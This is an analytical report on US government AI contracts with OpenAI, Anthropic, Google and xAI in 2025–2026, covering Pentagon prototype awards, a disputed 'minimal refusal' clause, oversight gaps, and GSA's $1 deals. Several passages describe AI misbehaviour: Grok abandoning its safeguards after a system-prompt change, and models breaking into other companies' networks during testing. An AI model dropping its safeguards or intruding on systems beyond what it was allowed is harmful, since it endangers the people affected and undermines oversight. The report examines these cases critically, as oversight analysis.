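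According to a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. If it signed the version with the clause, OpenAI accepted the wording about three weeks before it publicly criticized its rivals for weakening their guardrails.

OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement did not include it. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft.

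The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and asked for more time. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that it might be a draft, promised a full account of the error, and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

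Another Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and a later agreement had replaced it. The two sides did sign another version on February 27. It has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text before releasing it.

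The dispute appears unresolved. The signature page and the lawyer's first answer suggest that OpenAI accepted the clause, at least for a time. But OpenAI has flatly denied this, a claim the signed text could easily disprove, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. Publishing the February 6 contract would settle the question.

Even in its explanation, OpenAI concedes that the Pentagon proposed the wording, which shows what the customer wanted. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. The phrase could also describe a model like version A in the example above, which refuses only what it should. But the released clause does not specify which refusals to keep, as a contract for version A would need to.

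The request also shows how competition between suppliers could weaken safeguards even if no company is racing to build a more capable model. A customer with several suppliers can ask each of them to refuse less and point to a rival that already does. Anthropic had been advertising fewer refusals since June 2025. Competition can also favor stronger safeguards, as it did when OpenAI promoted its guardrails, but the Pentagon was the paying customer in this case.

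### What outsiders can check

Anyone can get a baseline by asking a public model to summarize a fake classified report, but nobody outside the classified networks can run the same test on Claude Gov. Cloud authorizations are easier to confirm. They show that a system protects its data to a certain standard, but not which requests the model will fulfill.

Much of the detail has come from lawsuits. Anthropic described its monitoring and its lack of access in its case against the government, which did not dispute the description. The Intercept's suit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four companies' contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section called "System Oversight" that is entirely blacked out, and that the papers released for xAI and Google contain no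 such section. Those two companies may still have oversight terms in their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet released. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained of "minimal transparency" about military AI in general, including how safe and effective the systems are.

Even Anthropic knows little about how agencies use Claude Gov. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The Pentagon and the cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with answers written by people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

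The organization that knows most about how these models behave is therefore also the customer that asked for fewer refusals. It will hear about needless refusals quickly because analysts will complain, but nobody is likely to complain when a model answers a request it should have refused. Congressional staff or an inspector general with the right clearances could look for those cases by giving a government version a fixed set of legitimate and improper requests. They could then publish the refusal rate for each type without revealing the prompts.

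## June and July 2025: the Pentagon's contracts with four companies

Until the summer of 2025, the US military mostly used frontier models through other companies' software. Then, within four weeks, the Pentagon signed agreements directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the government committed only about 1 percent of that at signing.

### Four awards in four weeks

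CDAO signed with OpenAI first. *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's daily list of large awards, includes OpenAI's other transaction agreement for prototypes to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains." "Enterprise" here means the work of running a large organization, such as purchasing, health care and paperwork.

OpenAI emphasized enterprise uses in its own announcement. It launched OpenAI for Government, an initiative for public-sector customers, and described the contract as a pilot program and the initiative's first partnership. Its examples, none of which involved combat, were helping service members and their families get health care, making sense of program and purchasing data, and supporting "proactive cyber defense." OpenAI said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies.

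The next day, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the office would announce partnerships with other frontier AI companies in the coming weeks. The four agreements also have consecutive serial numbers. CDAO therefore wanted several suppliers from the start, and the July awards were not only the result of OpenAI's rivals trying to catch up. CDAO had reasons to hurry, because it had lost key staff in the change of administration and faced rumors that the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with other offices. Breaking Defense observed that managing a major contract would help the office survive.

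On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's. It wanted to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, give the department more experience with frontier models, and help the companies understand national security needs. The companies would mainly develop "agentic AI workflows." A supply officer who needs a spare part might now search an inventory, email a depot and fill in a form. With an agentic workflow, she would describe the part, and the software would search for it, draft the request and send it to her for approval.

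Doug Matty, who ran CDAO, said AI was helping the Pentagon maintain strategic advantage over its adversaries. He spoke in terms of a race between states, but he proposed to buy commercial products and fit them into the department's work. CDAO made the awards under its own purchasing authority and presented them as proof that the Pentagon could buy at the pace of new technology.

Anthropic had been preparing for defense work for some time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude was also authorized for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work. Throughout this period, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon awarded the July contract with both prohibitions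 in place and did not begin pressing Anthropic to drop them until that fall.

Employee protests had ended Google's work on Project Maven, but the company now publicized its work with the Pentagon. In Google's announcement, Kelly (2025), who ran the company's federal sales, wrote that the award built on a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon."

### What the money was

The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) covers the three later awards. One went to AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. Since CDAO named xAI as a winner the same day, xAI almost certainly signed through AIQ Phase.

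Later figures come from HigherGov, which republishes federal contract records. Its record of OpenAI's agreement, *HQ08832590012*, runs to March 2026. Its records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) stop in August 2025, so they leave out any money the Pentagon added after that.

| Company | Award announced | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Latest recorded total | Recorded end date |
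|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,999 (March 2026) | June 15, 2027 |
| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 14, 2027 |
| Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 14, 2027 |
| xAI, as AIQ Phase | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million (August 2025) | July 14, 2027 |

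OpenAI's total grew by one dollar in nine months. During that time, the company signed the February 2026 amendment that opened classified networks to its models. Either the amendment brought in almost no money at first, or the Pentagon was paying for that work another way. Lawfare noted that OpenAI did not say what kind of contract the classified deal was, but the papers obtained by The Intercept suggest it was an update to the 2025 prototype agreement.

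Sources differ on when the agreements end. In its June notice, the Pentagon estimated that OpenAI would finish in July 2026, while The Intercept reported a two-year agreement. According to HigherGov, the agreement was originally due to end on June 15, 2026, and an amendment later added a year. The Pentagon also gave July 2026 as the completion date for the other three companies, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and the August 2025 records for all three list an end date of July 2027. The Pentagon was probably estimating when the first funded year of work would end. OpenAI, which had signed a month before the others, seems to have started with one year and received the second later.

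The Pentagon's notices list the four deals as prototype agreements, which can lead to production contracts without a new competition. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead called them indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, under which an agency orders goods or services as it needs them.

Even the full ceiling would have been small compared with most of these companies' revenue. A company that received its full $200 million over two years would have received $100 million a year. The table compares that figure, and the first $2 million, with revenue at the time. OpenAI's annual rate comes from The Express Tribune, and the quarterly figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, comes from Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*. Anthropic's is a projected annual figure from the end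 of 2025, which Poulson cites from the Financial Times in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

| Company | Revenue | Time needed to earn $2 million | $100 million as a share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion a year, as of June 2025 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | 1% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion a year, as of the end of 2025 | About 2 hours | 1.1% |
| Alphabet | $96.43 billion in the second quarter of 2025 | Under 3 minutes | 0.03% |

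xAI was a private company that did not publish its revenue. It was also the youngest of the four, so the ceiling may have meant more to it than to the others.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to have taken on this work for the income from these agreements. They may well have wanted what could follow, such as production contracts, a reputation as a trusted supplier, or a say in how the Pentagon uses AI. These are reasonable commercial motives, and a company could have them without being desperate for government money.

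In October 2025, US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI under a less famous agreement for a year of "AI platform training," according to HigherGov. Poulson pointed out that this was about 75 percent more than CDAO had obligated to the company. Paul Nakasone, the OpenAI board member, used to lead Cyber Command. OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about how it had handled a possible conflict of interest, but Poulson reported no evidence that Nakasone had any part in the award.

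Poulson blamed the lack of attention partly on poor disclosure. Other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending tracker, and the database that did list them was replaced in early 2026 by a system that requires users to log in. Any total for what the four companies have earned from the military is therefore likely to be too low. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had recommended better contracting data in its September 2025 report *Other Transaction Agreements*, because it would help the Pentagon itself judge whether such agreements work.

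### xAI's award and Grok's antisemitic posts

The week before the July awards, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced other antisemitic posts. xAI apologized and, according to The Express Tribune's *xAI lands $200 million US defence contract*, blamed a flawed update that had been active for about 16 hours. xAI said the update's instructions not to avoid politically offensive content had led Grok to abandon its safeguards. FedScoop noted that the Pentagon contract came days after the apology.

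Heidy Khlaaf saw the episode as a security problem. She told DefenseScoop that the cause was a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it reads a user's request. Changing those instructions is much easier than retraining a model, and xAI's staff had changed Grok's behavior for every user. Khlaaf argued that a company, or an adversary who infiltrated one, could push a military system toward a particular view in the same way.

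The Pentagon could reduce this risk by running a fixed version of Grok on a network it controls, so that edits to the public chatbot would not affect the version analysts use. Someone would still have to test that version for faults before it was installed, and CDAO would not tell DefenseScoop whether it had vetted any of the four companies' models before making the awards.

Critics also had reason to ask about xAI's influence in the government. Elon Musk, who controlled the company, had recently left the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. Fortune (2025) reported that he remained well connected in parts of the government. Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had joined xAI and was promoting its government plans online that day. DefenseScoop headlined its report *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned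 company, other firms*, and Senator Elizabeth Warren later questioned the Pentagon about the award.

There is little evidence that the Pentagon favored xAI. The company received the same sum as Anthropic and Google, for work described in the same words. CDAO had also planned more awards well before Grok's offensive posts, although the official who said so in June did not name the companies. But the equal terms don't explain why the Pentagon chose xAI. HigherGov lists the award as competed but gives the number of bidders as "not applicable," so outsiders can't tell which other companies the Pentagon considered or how it ranked them. Releasing the evaluations would do more to settle the question than any statement from either side.

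The Pentagon didn't let the incident delay xAI's award. That suggested to the other three companies that a public failure of safeguards would do little to hurt a supplier's standing with the Pentagon, at least at the prototype stage.

### What the companies agreed to do

The announcements gave few details of the work. More emerged in September 2026 from the contract papers that The Intercept had obtained through its lawsuit, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Though redacted, the papers describe a much closer relationship than a sale of software licenses.

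The companies agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, intelligence, logistics and decision-making. The Pentagon hoped they would then repeatedly refine their models for real problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In practice, a company and a military office would pick a task, try a model on it and adjust the model where it failed.

All four agreements also provided for information to flow both ways. The Pentagon could give the companies:

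- test datasets drawn from military uses
- briefings on its operations and the threats it faced
- its plans for adopting AI in future

The companies would report how well their models performed, describe current and likely uses, and predict where the technology was heading. They would also comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI. Google was to give officials classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries were using AI, and to lead seminars on using AI responsibly.

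The test datasets may have been worth more to the companies than the first $2 million. A developer can use good test questions to find a model's weak areas and train it to do better. Public benchmarks contain few questions about tasks such as interpreting a damaged intercept or planning a resupply under fire. Helping a customer adopt AI can therefore also help a developer build more capable AI, although The Intercept doesn't report which datasets the Pentagon handed over.

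The exchange also gave the companies a chance to advise the Pentagon on its strategy for buying products like theirs. Officials with little experience of frontier models have strong reason to consult the companies that make them, but a supplier is unlikely to recommend buying less AI or waiting a year. All four companies had the same right to comment, so none gained an obvious edge over the others, but the arrangement put them ahead of developers that had no contract.

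Engineers and policy experts from the companies would also take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. For instance, they might imagine that a rival state has a model that can find flaws in military software overnight, and work out which systems to disconnect first. These exercises cost little and can reveal that nobody knows who is supposed to make a decision.

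The Pentagon later amended the agreements to add products and services, but the government blacked out their descriptions. Under OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, the company will place engineers with military users to help them install and use its models. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands. OpenAI presented this as a safeguard, saying that its engineers would have security clearances and that cleared safety researchers would be involved.

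This is partly right, because an engineer who sits with the users can notice when they trust the model too much, which is hard to learn from company headquarters when the network is classified. But the engineer is there to make the system work for the command, and would be under pressure to fix whatever slows it down.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers showed engineers working in close coordination with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought that agreements to work on "autonomous systems" cast doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic later claimed to have set. The evidence for close collaboration is strong, but there is weaker evidence for what the engineers built, because an autonomous system could be a weapon, a supply vehicle or a program that patches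 computers, and the redactions make it impossible to tell which the Pentagon meant.

### Whether suppliers should forecast their own risks

The contracts also required "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which the companies would predict what might go wrong with their next models. The aim was "to avoid strategic surprise." For example, the Pentagon would want to know in advance if a coming model could break into networks on its own, so that it could handle its own copy safely and because an adversary might soon have a similar model.

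Khlaaf objected to giving suppliers this job. She told The Intercept that companies had a conflict of interest in reporting on the risks of their own products, and that letting them determine risks with life-or-death consequences undermined democracy. She thought their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to focus on dangers that suited them, such as an AI arms race, which is also an argument for buying their products.

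She also doubted that the companies were competent to do it, pointing to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. The break-ins were a serious failure of control, but the public learned about them because the developers reported them, which suggests that information from suppliers is worth having.

The main argument in the contracts for involving the companies is that they know about upcoming models. A developer works with a new model for months before a customer sees it, and knows which problems appeared in training and which fixes failed. An outside tester would start with none of this knowledge.

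Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led one of the offices that later became CDAO, told DefenseScoop in August 2025 that anyone using these models in real operations needed confidence in them. He said that confidence should come from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run its own tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their model weights, which would let it examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic said it does not share its weights.

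Shanahan's approach is the better one as long as the government can do its half. Khlaaf doubted that it could, noting that the Pentagon had recently halved its independent office for operational testing and that proper testing usually takes much longer than CDAO had taken over the four awards. CDAO replied only that it would assess the risks and opportunities during prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout. Shanahan thought CDAO had missed an easy chance to explain how it would test the models.

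Developers normally test a prototype while building it, and Khlaaf accepted that some research contracts don't need a full assessment beforehand. She argued that these contracts did, because they were meant to address critical national security problems. She also warned that experiments can do harm. If the Pentagon trains a model on sensitive data, a skilled questioner may be able to extract some of it. Small errors in routine paperwork can also accumulate and lead to a fatal decision. Choosing the data for an experiment carefully can reduce the first risk, but paperwork errors are harder to manage because few people will think of a supply form as safety-critical.

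### From prototypes to GenAI.mil

Most of what the four companies built under these agreements is still secret. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks, but could not describe them. Some of the Pentagon's access to commercial models did not depend on the new work. When CDAO announced the July awards, it was already supplying recent models to the combatant commands through an Army system run on software from the company Ask Sage, and to other staff through data platforms such as Maven Smart System.

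The most visible result of the Pentagon's effort to adopt commercial AI is GenAI.mil, the portal it opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to arrive, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out.

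By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used the portal and sent tens of millions of prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. That is roughly four in ten of those eligible, which is fast adoption for any software in an organization of this size. But users averaged only between 8 and 76 prompts each over about five months, so many had probably tried it a few times and gone back to their usual way of working.

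The work is mostly clerical. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, all of which involve a lot of documents. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of setting up a repeatable way to fill out travel forms. These uses are close to what OpenAI described when it announced its contract in June 2025, but very different from the warfighting prototypes in the released papers.

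An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on one supplier. With three companies' models in one portal, an officer who dislikes Gemini's answer can put the same question to ChatGPT or Grok. This is less convenient for the companies than for the Pentagon. Google lost the advantage of being the only supplier, and each company must now keep its product good and cheap enough to stay in the portal.

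The July 2025 award probably did not pay for Google's early lead. CDAO obligated $1,999,998 to the company, or about 67 cents for each of 3 million people. Either the Pentagon paid for Gemini through another agreement, or Google supplied it for very little.

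## August and September 2025: models for a dollar or less per agency

In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced deals with each of the four companies that had signed with the Pentagon that summer, offering their models for a dollar or less per agency. GSA buys common goods and services for the government. It negotiated the deals through OneGov, a program it started in April 2025 to negotiate software prices as though all the agencies were one customer. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, months before the model was added to the Pentagon's portal in December 2025.

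These were government-wide deals, mostly for civilian office work. Paulo Carvao of Harvard Kennedy School has pointed out that agencies are likely to use the models mainly for tasks such as summarizing long documents and comparing proposals. But the civilian and military markets are connected. xAI's agreement included an upgrade path to versions of Grok that match the Pentagon's Impact Levels, and in 2026 GSA removed Anthropic from its catalog for five weeks because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The prices are also some evidence that the companies were competing hard.

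### The offers and their terms

On August 5, GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. It announced OpenAI's $1 price the next day. In the announcement, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead," and Anthropic did so six days later.

| Company | Announced in 2025 | Product | Price per agency | Term | Eligible |
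|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 6 | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | Federal agencies |
| Anthropic | August 12 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts |
| Google | Later in August | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | One year | Federal agencies |
| xAI | September 25 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

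OpenAI added introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. It brought in two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group, and promised not to train its models on what employees typed or the answers they received, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*. Anthropic offered technical help. Congress and the courts each had to approve its deal and order through their own contracts. GSA said the executive-branch part of the offer covered civilian agencies, so it apparently excluded the Pentagon. xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies use Grok, and GSA advertised the deal as its cheapest and longest for AI so far.

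In September, GSA also announced an arrangement with Meta for Llama. Llama was already free to download, so there was little to negotiate. An agency that chose Llama still had to pay for computers and engineers to run it, whereas the other companies ran their models for the agency.

FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* observed that prices seemed to fall with each deal as the companies undercut one another. OpenAI's and xAI's prices differed by only 58 cents per agency, too little to affect anyone's budget. The difference was worth more as publicity, and the extra six months in xAI's deal were worth more than the 58 cents.

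Near-zero introductory prices are an ordinary way to sell software, and a company can use them without being in a race to build more capable AI. Microsoft's OneGov deal included a free year of its Copilot assistant, and the AI search company Perplexity later charged agencies 25 cents. Anthropic's speed in matching OpenAI suggests that it didn't want to leave the government market to a rival, but GSA had put both companies on its schedule on the same day and was openly asking for more offers.

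### How much money the companies gave up

Before the deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user per year on GSA's schedule. In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson said an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and one with 5,000 users $955,000, but each would now pay $1. GSA's *OneGov IT* page later listed the offer as $1 per user, but the spokesperson had explicitly said that $1 covered all of an agency's users.

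OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026) reported that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT through the company's existing agreements. At $191 per user per year, a million users would have brought in $191 million a year, or about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in June 2025.

That is an upper limit on the revenue OpenAI gave up. Some of the million work for states and cities, and few agencies would have bought a full-price subscription for every employee. If agencies had paid for one in ten employees, OpenAI would have given up about $19 million, plus whatever it cost to serve the other 900,000. Even $19 million is more than nine times the $2 million the Pentagon committed when it signed OpenAI's prototype agreement.

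GSA (2026) attributes about $1.4 billion in savings to OneGov's AI agreements, which it says have given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That comes to $400 per employee, about twice the old price of ChatGPT. Many employees probably have access to several products, which would explain part of the gap. But GSA doesn't say in the announcement how it calculated the figure. A discount from the list price is a saving only if the agency would otherwise have paid that price, so an agency that never planned to buy ChatGPT for 5,000 people did not save $955,000 by getting it for a dollar.

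Agencies paid the companies very little. By May 2026, they had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). If 120 of those orders were for the offers at a dollar or less, the companies would have received at most $120 in total from them.

### What a seller gains from a price near zero

The companies gain mainly by getting agency staff used to their products. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in a webinar that she would weep if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. She argued that the cheap deals may not lock an agency into a product technically, but that people stay with what they know because switching is such a pain.

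Suppose an agency trains 1,000 employees for two hours each to use one company's model. If their time costs $60 an hour, the same training on a rival's product would cost $120,000 in staff time. In the renewal year, the first company could therefore charge up to $120 more per user than an equally good rival before switching would save the agency money. The agency would also have to redo any custom chatbots it had built and any connections between the model and its records. Free training and visiting engineers help an agency get started but also make switching more expensive.

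A large government customer also helps an AI company with security approvals. GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI) advises buyers to reuse approvals that other agencies have already granted, so the first customer makes later sales easier. GSA also gave AI companies priority in FedRAMP reviews, and by early 2026 ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government had authorizations at the Low level, which is for less sensitive data than Moderate or High.

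The deals were also a cheap way to please the administration. Each company charged between 42 cents and a dollar per agency, and in return got to appear in a government announcement as a contributor to American leadership in AI. Altman presented OpenAI's offer as delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Musk thanked Trump by name. Amodei said that wider access to Claude would help the federal workforce "maintain our competitive advantage."

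### Lock-in, fair competition and gifts

Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that the companies wanted him to build his organization's work around their products. He expected to still be locked in when the price rose from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute."

Microsoft set a recent precedent when it offered federal customers a free security upgrade after a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica found that agencies that installed the upgrade had little choice but to pay for more expensive subscriptions after the trial, because switching to a competitor would be cumbersome and costly. A former Microsoft salesperson said the offer succeeded beyond anything the company had imagined. Microsoft has said its only goal was to respond to an urgent request from the Biden administration for better security.

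Procurement rules use the term "buying in" for part of this problem. It means offering a price below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later through contract changes or expensive follow-on work. The rules don't forbid low bids outright, but contracting officers are supposed to guard against the later overcharge. Tillipman thought agencies could best do this before they depended on the tools, and urged them to secure their terms and build the capacity to walk away. Most agencies had little information about later prices. Google's reseller said customers would have to renew at a per-user price, and OpenAI's said prices would depend on the number of users, while Anthropic's gave no renewal terms.

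Low prices can also shut out smaller competitors. A startup with a better tool for reading regulations might reasonably charge $50 per user, but it would struggle to persuade an agency to buy it if the agency already had ChatGPT for all its employees for $1. Unlike OpenAI, most startups can't afford to forgo $19 million for a year or two.

Federal law also restricts free help. The Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, partly because a volunteer might later demand payment, and agencies usually need authority from Congress to accept gifts. Charging a dollar makes the deal a purchase, which may be why these companies charged anything at all. The underlying worry remains, because an agency that gets a $191,000 service for $1 is receiving something Congress did not pay for, from a company that hopes the same officials will buy more.

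GSA denies that the deals lock agencies in. It says in its FAQ that agencies remain free to choose other products and must still seek quotes and document their orders under the usual rules. Laura Stanton, acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. Another official said GSA had deliberately put time limits on the deals to lower the barrier to entry. Emily Murphy, who used to run GSA, said an agency paying full price would have faced the same integration and maintenance costs.

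GSA is right that offers from several companies at once are safer than one free upgrade from a supplier that already dominates. An agency could try ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a total of $2.47 and find out which one its staff preferred. GSA's defense is weaker on renewal prices, because it could have insisted on a published price for the second year in August 2025, when the companies were eager to enter the federal market and it had the most bargaining power.

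### Anthropic's removal and return

The first serious disruption came from the government on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's talks with the Pentagon over limits on military use broke down. That day, GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, GSA's platform for trying out different models. Gruenbaum said Anthropic's OneGov deal had been terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

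Several civilian organizations were using Claude by then. Axios reported that it was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used it to plan a drive on Mars. These users now faced the costs of switching for a reason unrelated to price or quality.

A federal judge paused the order with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 3, GSA restored Anthropic to its earlier status (Lyskawa, 2026, *GSA Restores Anthropic Technology Post-Injunction*). The reseller Carahsoft later offered Claude for $1 again, through August 10. The episode gives agencies a second reason to avoid depending on one supplier, since they can lose access to a model even when they and the company both want to continue.

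### What replaced the dollar

As the deals neared their end, the Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, warned that agencies might cut back on AI because they had not budgeted for the full cost. It recommended buying through platforms that offer many models, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). The budget problem was real, but the group's members include Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell such platforms.

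OpenAI announced its new terms on September 10, 2026. Anthropic first extended its $1 offer to the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then announced new terms on October 27. Google has instead extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's price list, updated on November 25, 2026, shows the following.

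| Company | Current OneGov price | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off metered use | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off metered use | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

Under metered pricing, an agency pays for the tokens it uses, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Neither company requires a minimum purchase, and both have extended the discount to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI also waives its usual license fee of $15 per user per month, or $180 a year, which is close to the old $191. Agencies therefore pay OpenAI only for usage, at half price.

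An agency's bill depends on how much its staff use the models. If 1,000 employees each use $20 worth of tokens a month at standard rates, the agency pays $120,000 a year at half price, less than it would have paid under the old schedule. If 50 of those employees are programmers who each use $1,000 worth a month through AI agents, the bill rises to $414,000, and the programmers, 5 percent of the staff, account for almost three-quarters of it. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cited warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

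The enormous price rise that Horton feared has not happened so far. The new prices are well below commercial rates, and an agency can stop using either product without breaking a spending commitment. But the companies have replaced a fixed price of $1 with one that rises with use, after a year that encouraged staff to use the tools more. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for IT products, has said that OneGov prices will "eventually increase," according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

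### Whether agencies went on to pay

Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reported that use across federal civilian agencies had risen about twentyfold in a year, and that around 500 federal, state and local organizations now used Claude. Weekly users of Claude for Government had risen about eightfold since February. Anthropic did not give the starting numbers. Most of this growth came while agencies could get Claude for a dollar, so it is better evidence that staff like the product than that agencies will pay for it.

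The switch to metered pricing is also weak evidence of demand, because an offer with no minimum costs an agency nothing if nobody uses it. Individual contracts are better evidence. The Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, Google's office software, under a five-year contract worth $89 million. Executives from Google and Carahsoft said OneGov savings had made the contract possible. It shows how a discount can lead to a large sale, but the sale was for email and document software rather than the 47-cent Gemini offer.

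The Department of Health and Human Services was the first agency to take ChatGPT for $1, but by October 2026 it had also made an award to Anthropic without competition, as FedScoop reported. The department was evidently willing to buy a second model even though it already had one for almost nothing. That counts against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, although making an award without competition raises separate questions about fairness.

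The cheap offers very likely led to some paid use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because agencies that have built a model into their daily work will find it hard to stop using it once they are charged by usage. The amount of paid use is still unknown. Agencies first had to pay for ChatGPT by the token in the federal budget year that began on October 1, 2026, and neither GSA nor the companies have published what agencies have spent since then. Google and xAI do not yet know whether their users would pay.

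## 2026: the dispute over who sets the limits on military use

The contracts of July 2025 did not settle what would happen if the Pentagon wanted a use that a supplier prohibited. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and OpenAI had signed an agreement for the same classified networks.

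### The January directive and the February deadline

In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under this language, the government may use a model for anything the law permits, and the supplier can't add limits of its own.

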